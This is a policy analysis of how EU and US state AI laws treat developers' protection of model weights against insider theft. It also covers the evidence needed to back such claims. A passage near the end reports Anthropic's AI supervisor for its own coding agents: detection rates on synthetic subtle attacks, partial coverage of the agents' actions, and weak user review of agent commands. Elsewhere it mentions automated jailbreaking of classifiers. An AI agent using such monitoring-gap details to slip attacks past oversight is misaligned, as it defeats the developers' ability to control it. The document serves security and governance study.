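This chapter lists insiders as a threat. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organization, explains that the security measures a provider needs depend on the "Security Goal" it sets, but include protection against insider threats. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also lists insider risks among the things providers must address.

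A template by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes controls such as encrypting the weights, limiting unmonitored internal access to them, and taking measures against insider threats. METR (2025) based the template mainly on the chapter but warns that it may not fully adhere to the code. The template exempts models less capable than an open-weight model already on the market, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing them when a better model is free to download.

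A limit on unmonitored internal access mainly affects people who are allowed to use the weights, since no one else should have access. A provider that adopts the template would therefore restrict the kind of employees whom Anthropic excluded from its claim in May 2025, but it would not have to promise that the restrictions will work.

Providers can substitute other controls in two ways. A provider that doesn't sign the code may comply with the AI Act by other appropriate methods. For signatories, the chapter's recitals in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) recognize alternative means if the provider can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" and greater efficiency. For example, a signatory might argue that hardware that cannot output the weights protects them at least as well as requiring a colleague's approval. A provider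 that replaces a control this way must still protect against the same attackers.

It's less clear whether a signatory could protect only against insiders who lack access to the weights. The term "insider threats" doesn't distinguish between insiders, so a lawyer could argue that stopping some of them is enough. But signatories also agree to read every commitment in light of the chapter's aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which weakens that argument. An engineer who can copy the weights is normally a greater risk than an accountant who can't. The provider would need a reason to think otherwise, such as Anthropic's argument that few employees are capable of theft. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, could reject that reason.

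### The three state laws

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes Illinois as the third state to adopt the same core template. California came first, with SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and, in March 2026, amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

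The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties relevant to insiders fall on "large frontier developers", meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a policy for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must address ten subjects, including how the developer protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". New York and Illinois use the same words.

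This wording avoids two of the problems with Anthropic's footnote. "Unauthorized" describes the transfer, not the person's access, so it covers an engineer who is allowed to work with the weights but not to take them. The list includes both internal and external parties, so nobody has to decide whether a contractor or a cloud company's technician is an insider.

None of the three laws defines "unreleased." Claude's weights might count as unreleased for as long as Anthropic keeps them private, or only until it launches the model. The laws all use "release date" for a model's launch, which supports the second, narrower reading. But "unreleased" describes the weights, which the developer still keeps private after launch, when a stolen copy is no less dangerous. On the narrower reading, the framework wouldn't have to explain how the developer protects the weights of any model that customers already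 use.

### A published policy, but no minimum

California requires developers to describe their security but lets them decide how strong it should be. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could probably comply by describing its defences against outsiders and stating that it doesn't claim to stop engineers who have access to the weights.

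The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is somewhat stricter than the laws in California and Illinois. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas the other two require a description of how the developer "approaches" each one, so a single sentence excluding some employees might not be enough in New York. The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office may consider further reporting and publication requirements, but the act doesn't mention minimum levels of security.

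The duty to publish a framework under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the act takes effect. Large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year from that date. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. California's bill once included audits from 2030, but legislators removed them to address opponents' concerns.

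Under the Illinois act, auditors check whether a developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, including the rule that it must follow its own framework. They can see unredacted documents, although the developer may require them to read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes. They must also assess the developer's "internal controls" in detail. The act doesn't make clear whether these include technical controls on the weights or only management procedures for following the framework. Its one example, the appointment and authority of senior staff, suggests only management procedures.

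### Breaking a framework and changing it

A developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty in all three states. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. California's bill originally set a maximum of $10 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

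These penalties make it riskier to promise a result, such as that no engineer acting alone can take the weights, than to promise to operate particular controls. But a developer can weaken its promise by changing its framework. Under all three laws, if it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the laws set no standard for the justification. Anthropic's brief explanation of its May 2025 amendment might well have met the justification requirement.

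Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or their compliance with their frameworks. This could matter for a launch announcement that claims protection against "sophisticated non-state attackers" when a footnote elsewhere excludes the company's own engineers. The prohibition doesn't apply to statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a company could defend itself by pointing to the published footnote.

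The laws also affect employees who report weak security. Suppose an engineer finds a weakness that makes the weights easy to steal and violates her company's framework. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but legislators removed contractors from that protection. An older California law protects employees more generally if they report a violation of the law, so it might cover her. If the company then narrows its framework, the weakness may no longer be a violation, and she could lose her protection in California unless her job includes assessing or managing such risks. Illinois protects any employee from retaliation for telling a government agency in good faith about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, so an engineer there could still report the weakness. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

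### Thefts that developers don't have to report

All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but theft of the weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The definition appears in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, and the other two states repeat it. If an engineer sold the weights to a competitor and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this part of the definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

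When a theft does qualify, California requires the developer to report it within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours after the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Developers must also warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this duty doesn't apply when a developer learns that a terrorist group has its weights, because the theft isn't a critical safety incident until someone is hurt.

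The states keep these reports confidential and publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The public record of insider theft could therefore remain almost as incomplete as it is now.

### A developer narrows its claim a week before a launch

Anthropic amended its policy in May 2025, before any of these duties applied. Another large developer might do the same in 2028, when all of them will apply. In this hypothetical case, the developer has signed the EU's code and has promised in its framework to protect the weights against most insiders. On 1 June it narrows that promise to exclude employees with access to the weights, and on 8 June it launches a new model in the EU and all three states. The table shows what it would have to do and what the texts leave unclear.

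| Regime | What the developer must provide | What it must justify | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The unredacted new framework, to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it | How and why it changed the framework, in a changelog | Whether it may change the framework this late; whether its security is still "adequate" |
| California | A transparency report by 8 June; the new framework by 1 July if the change is material | The change, publicly, by 1 July | What counts as material |
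| New York | The same | The same | What counts as material; whether the exclusion is detailed enough |
| Illinois | The same, and later a redacted audit report | The same | What counts as material; whether the auditor examines technical security |

None of the state laws defines "material". The developer might call its edit minor, as Anthropic did, but an attorney general would have a good argument that the edit is material, because it changes which thefts would break the promise. If the developer wrongly decided that the edit was not material and published no justification, good faith would not be a complete defence, because the good-faith exception covers only false or misleading statements. The size of the penalty would still depend on how serious the violation was.

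Under the 30-day limit, the public might not see the justification until 23 days after the launch. But waiting would be risky for the developer, because its transparency report has to summarize the steps it took to fulfil its framework for the new model. If its website still showed the old promise on 8 June, readers would think the promise applied to that model, and the report could be misleading.

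The developer might also try to redact the exclusion, since all three states allow redactions necessary to protect its cybersecurity. It could argue that thieves would learn from the exclusion where its defences are weakest. It would then have to describe the kind of information it had removed and explain why, as far as it could without defeating the redaction's purpose. The laws don't make clear whether a developer ever needs to hide what a promise covers, as opposed to the details of a control. In the EU, the AI Office would still see the full text.

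The EU's timetable is harder for the developer to meet. Under the code, a signatory confirms its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. If this deadline also applies to framework updates, the developer has missed it by a week and would have to delay the launch or use the old framework. But the deadline appears in the measure on creating a framework, and the measure on updates doesn't repeat it, so the developer could argue that it met the deadline when it confirmed the original version.

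The developer's reason for the change matters more in the EU than in the American states. A signatory must reassess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe it has failed, or will fail, to follow it in a material way. The assessment must record any failures and the reasons for them. So if the developer narrowed its promise because its controls couldn't stop an engineer with access, it would have to write that down. It must also assess the model's risks before launch and, if the risks aren't acceptable, add safety or security measures rather than only amend its framework.

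In the American states, the amendment would not excuse an earlier breach. If the developer's controls fell short of the old promise in May, it may already have violated its framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. As with Anthropic's policy, this would depend on whether the framework already applied to the new model during testing. The Illinois auditor would be well placed to find out because it would have access to the unredacted documents, but it might not report until months after the launch. The developer would then have another 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

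## What evidence would support a claim about insiders?

The American state laws forbid misleading claims about safety but don't say what evidence a developer needs before making one. A developer might claim that no single employee or contractor can take a model's weights out of the company before someone stops them. This goes further than Anthropic's claim of May 2025 because it covers engineers who have access to the weights. It doesn't cover two employees who work together, or an employee who misuses an unguarded model without copying it. No evidence could prove the claim outright, so a careful developer would say only that an attempt would very probably fail.

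### A safety case in four parts

The claim holds if four smaller claims are true.

| Smaller claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows every route to the weights | An inventory of copies, and of the people and programs that can read them, to which independent searchers could add nothing | A copy or an account missing from the inventory |
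| Every route needs a second person's approval | Records that match each access to an approval; approvers who refuse staged dishonest requests | An access without approval, or approvers who accept weak excuses |
| Nobody can switch off a control alone | Failed attempts to do so by people with an administrator's permissions | One administrator who can add an approver, edit the logs or raise the limit on outgoing data |
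| Removing the weights takes longer than detecting and stopping the transfer | The limit on outgoing data, and response times in staged thefts | A staged theft that finishes before anyone blocks it |

Approval and the limit on outgoing data are separate barriers. An engineer who gets approval for an honest repair and then starts copying the weights has passed the first barrier, but she still has to move the file out in time. Neither barrier works on a route the company doesn't know about. If a forgotten server holds a copy of the weights, nobody approves access to it, and perhaps nothing limits its traffic. An administrator who can turn off both barriers creates the same problem. A developer with little time for testing should therefore start by looking for unknown routes and checking whether any administrator can turn off both barriers.

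### Finding every route

Showing that an inventory is complete is harder than writing one, and a single missing entry can defeat the whole case. RAND warns that a thief can steal the weights from a less secure copy even if other systems holding them are secure, and that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another.

A company can estimate how many routes to the weights it has missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 routes and the other finds 15, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 60 percent of the first team's routes. If it also found 60 percent of all routes, there are about 25 in total. Together the teams found 23, so they missed about two. The true number is probably higher, because a route that is hard for one team to find is likely to be hard for the other too.

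Programs that serve the model read the weights without anyone approving each read, so the developer has to show instead that nobody can change such a program alone. In 2025 Anthropic required additional reviews for only "some changes" to sensitive code and did not say which, so outsiders can't tell whether one engineer could have altered a program that already had access.

### Checking that approval is real

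An auditor can compare the system's records of who read the weights with its records of approvals. A small sample can reveal careless practice but could easily miss a single theft. If the auditor checks 300 randomly chosen accesses and finds an approval for each, the rate of unapproved access could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For a company with 10,000 accesses a year, that would be about 100 unapproved accesses. Software can check all 10,000, but the result is reliable only if the thief couldn't alter the records.

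Matching records show that someone clicked "approve", but not that they read the request. The time approvers take is a useful clue, because someone who always answers within five seconds can't be examining the justification. A more direct test is to send approvers staged requests with false but plausible reasons. If they refuse 27 out of 30, the best estimate of their refusal rate for such requests is 90 percent, although with so few tests the true rate could be from about 73 to 98 percent.

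Anthropic has published discouraging evidence about a similar kind of approval. Its coding agent, Claude Code, usually has to ask before running a command that the user hasn't already allowed. In February 2026 the company reported that users' review of these commands appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought the likely reason was that users almost never find anything malicious, so they become less careful. Most users also approved code changes and simple commands automatically. Approvers may take more care over a colleague's request to access the weights, which is rarer and more serious. But they too will almost never see a malicious request, so a developer shouldn't assume they are careful without testing them.

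### Exceptions and administrators

An exception is permission to operate without a control, for example because an old system can't support it. Exceptions vary widely in seriousness, so the exception rate alone is weak evidence about insiders. A useful record would list the exceptions that let one person reach the weights, who approved each one and how long it lasted.

How long each exception stays open matters as much as how many there are. If four such exceptions arise in a year and each stays open for 30 days, an insider could have an opening for up to 120 days, about a third of the year. If the company closes each one in three days, the maximum falls to 12 days.

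In its 2025 launch report, Anthropic said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses", better measure whether staff resolved exceptions on time, and shorten the delays between a risk appearing, being discovered and being treated. These are the right things to measure for this part of the case, but the report contains no figures for them.

Testers with an administrator's ordinary permissions should check whether they can create new exceptions for themselves, since a low exception rate can't rule this out. Working alone, they should try to approve their own request, delete a log entry, raise the data limit, and use the emergency procedure. If any attempt succeeds, the developer has to fix the weakness or stop making the claim.

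### Timing a theft

Finally, the company has to show that removing the weights would take longer than detecting the transfer and then stopping it. At 10 megabits per second, as calculated earlier, an insider would need about 22 hours to remove a compressed copy of 100 gigabytes. If the security team takes at most three hours to notice a staged theft at that speed and one hour to block it, the margin is 18 hours. The company also has to stage slow thefts that continue for weeks and attempts to carry a storage device out of the building.

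A developer can respond quickly to an incident that it was slow to detect. In the incident with the data-labelling contractors, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but The Next Web reported that the route had been open for several weeks. A safety case that counted only the 90 minutes would greatly understate the period of exposure.

Anthropic has published detection figures for its own coding agents, which it also regards as possible insiders. In a pilot test, an AI supervisor flagged 91 percent of 187 synthetic records of subtle attacks, 98 percent of 46 records from one outside group and all 37 from another. These results are more useful than a statement that monitoring exists, but they apply only to actions the supervisor reviews. For more than 90 percent of employees, the supervisor ran on at least 10 percent of the agent's code edits and commands.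 At exactly 10 percent coverage, it would flag about 9 percent of isolated bad actions, though it would have more chances to catch an attack with many steps.

The supervisor raised around 10,000 flags a week, but the pilot did not test the model that filtered out false alarms, and a researcher read only about 20 of the records in full each week. For human insiders, too, a developer would need to test the whole sequence, from the suspicious act to the person who blocks it.

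### What Anthropic's 2025 evidence supports

Much of the evidence Anthropic published when it activated ASL-3, such as the total of more than 100 new controls, shows how much work it had done. One of the controls it described in most detail allows only approved software to run on employees' devices. This mainly stops malware, so it does more against outsiders than against an engineer using the company's own tools. The number of controls also doesn't measure protection, because some controls matter far more than others. RAND found that its experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each security level than about which ones mattered most.

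The staffing figure also measures effort. Anthropic had expected to need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security and related work, and it reported 5.2 percent, near the bottom of that range. The percentage doesn't show how many of those employees investigate insider threats rather than, say, work on software flaws. It would support the case about insiders only if the company also showed what these employees did, for example, that someone who could block a transfer was on duty at all hours.

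Audits can provide stronger evidence, depending on what the auditors examine. A design audit checks whether the controls would work if everyone followed the plan, and could reveal that one administrator has too much power. An operational audit checks whether people follow the plan. Google's alert for when an employee's badge and computer are in different places might have passed a design audit, but it would have failed a test in which an intern swiped Ding's badge.

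Outside auditors had examined an early design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls. The standard called for plans to audit the controls in operation by checking samples, and for periodic tests by leading experts. The launch report says the company will continue to have outsiders review how well its controls work, but gives no results of such an audit. It lists certifications that required audits, including SOC 2 Type 2, a common assessment of whether a company's controls worked over a period. However, the company defines the system that a SOC 2 audit covers, so the certification doesn't show that anyone tested access to the weights.

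Anthropic also employed outside red-teamers. It said they looked for weaknesses that could compromise the protection of the weights, but did not say whether any of them started with an engineer's access. Testers who fail to break in from outside learn little about what an engineer could do.

Two-party authorization and limits on outgoing data bear directly on insiders. So do the exceptions, which count against the case until the company shows that none of them leads to the weights. In the table that matches Anthropic's measures to its standard, insider threats appear by name only in the entry on partners such as cloud companies. That entry requires partners to have protections against insider threats, review code with more than one person and control the approval of access. It is relevant to Habryka's concern about the hosts' staff, but it describes what partners must do, not how well they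 do it.

The published evidence therefore describes a sensible design but does not show that the controls would stop an engineer who had access. Anthropic did not claim that they would, and said it was not declaring "total assurance" even against the threats it did cover.

### Tests that start from an employee's access

RAND recommends testing defenses against insider threats starting at SL3. It says the developer should hire an elite outside team, fund it well, show it the design and code, and give it more access than an outsider would have. At SL4, RAND adds regular test attempts to steal the weights, some automated and some by hand, and occasional tests of employees' integrity.

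A developer could give testers a researcher's laptop, account and badge, and ask them to remove a dummy file as large as the weights. It should repeat the test with the permissions of an on-call engineer, an administrator and an agency contractor, because each can reach different systems. The security staff on duty shouldn't know when a test will happen, or the response times will be misleading. The developer can also plant a few weaknesses for the testers to find. If they miss most of them, their failure to steal the file is only weak evidence that the defences work.

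Even a perfect result leaves considerable doubt when there are few tests. If all of 20 attempts fail, the chance of success could still be about 14 percent, by the same arithmetic as for the audit sample. Lowering that figure to 1 percent would take about 300 attempts, all of them failures, which is practical only with automation. But automated attempts tend to resemble one another, so they may miss a method that a clever employee would think of.

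Anthropic has published this kind of result for jailbreaks. It compared its automated attack system with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system did at least as well in all 24 comparisons and better in 23. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic reported these results without publishing the jailbreaks. A convincing test needs a good attacker, and the comparison shows that the automated system is one. It does not show that the classifiers are safe. Neither the May 2025 launch report nor the lists of security controls and goals that Anthropic published in 2026 include a comparable result for a staged theft by an employee.

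### What employees can judge

Employees can assess security continuously and with little effort by asking how they would steal the weights, and they know shortcuts that an auditor may never hear about. Excluding insiders from a security claim weakens this check, as Greenblatt pointed out. It also makes it harder for an engineer to convince colleagues that a weakness exists, because they can easily follow an argument about what they could do themselves but may know little about criminal hackers.

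An engineer can still check part of a company's claim after the company excludes insiders from it. Criminals who hijack an engineer's account are still in scope, so she can ask how someone controlling her laptop would steal the weights without her help. If they could just copy the file, the company has failed to meet even the amended standard. She can no longer object to methods that need her cooperation, such as lying to an approver in person or carrying a drive out of the building.

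An employee may wrongly believe that a theft would be easy because she doesn't know about a hidden alarm, or that it would be impossible because she has never seen the storage system. She can't safely find out by trying. She may also own shares in the company or worry about her career. Greenblatt doubted that ordinary employees could change major decisions by pressuring the leadership, though he thought empirical evidence might.

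A company could make better use of insiders' knowledge by running an anonymous survey that asks everyone with access whether they could remove the weights and how. If 95 out of 100 people said no, the other five answers would be the most useful, and testers could try each method. The company would have to protect the answers, because together they would be a guide to stealing its model.

### Secrecy and independent review

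Developers have good reasons to keep some of this evidence secret. A thief who knows what volume of data triggers an alert can stay below it, and a list of open exceptions would show a spy agency where to attack. RAND accepts that security teams can't responsibly share everything. It also warns that when a company is responsible for more than its own finances, one team's idiosyncratic view of security can affect many people outside the company.

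Secrecy about controls is harder to justify as a defense against insiders than against outsiders, because insiders already know much of what the public doesn't. Anthropic, for example, gives its unredacted roadmap to all full-time employees. A control that works only while it is secret offers little protection against people who have read its description. This is a reason to test controls against informed employees, but not to publish everything, since the details could still help outside attackers.

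A developer could publish many results without revealing much detail. For example, it could publish the number of people who can run their own code on the weights, read them directly or copy them, with separate figures for employees, contractors and partners' staff. Readers could then judge whether the number is low enough, without having to guess the number itself as Greenblatt and Habryka did. Bad results are more sensitive. If four of 20 staged thefts succeeded, the developer would reasonably want to fix the weakness before announcing it, and the public would need some assurance that the developer had done so.

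If an independent reviewer sees the secret material, readers don't have to rely only on the company's word that the omissions are justified. Anthropic has tried this for a related danger, sabotage by its own models. It gave the text redacted from its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 to an internal team that challenges its safety arguments, to technical employees more broadly, and to METR (Anthropic, 2025). For its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it would ask reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2026) reviewed that report with access to redacted passages and other nonpublic evidence.

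METR mainly evaluates AI models, and a review of weight security would need different skills. The reviewer would have to test, for example, whether an administrator can disable an alarm. That would take security testers and permission to stage thefts, because reading documents would show only how the defences were designed. The reviewer's staff would become insiders in some sense, as they would know where the defences are weak, but they could do most of the work without access to the real weights.

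A reviewer whom the developer chooses and pays may also not be independent. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports and has had to approve the reviewers. The February report included a section on weight security, so the Trust could ask for a review of that subject. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with more access to internal information than outsiders usually get. It set a deadline of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support such access, including who would pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

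The reviewer would still need to tell the public more than that security is adequate. A useful summary would give the exact claim, the number of people with each kind of access, the jobs testers started from, and how many thefts they attempted and completed. It would say whether any open exception let one person reach the weights alone, and whether anything in the redacted material changed the conclusion. It would also need a date, because a new data center or a change to the approval software could create an untested route to the weights.
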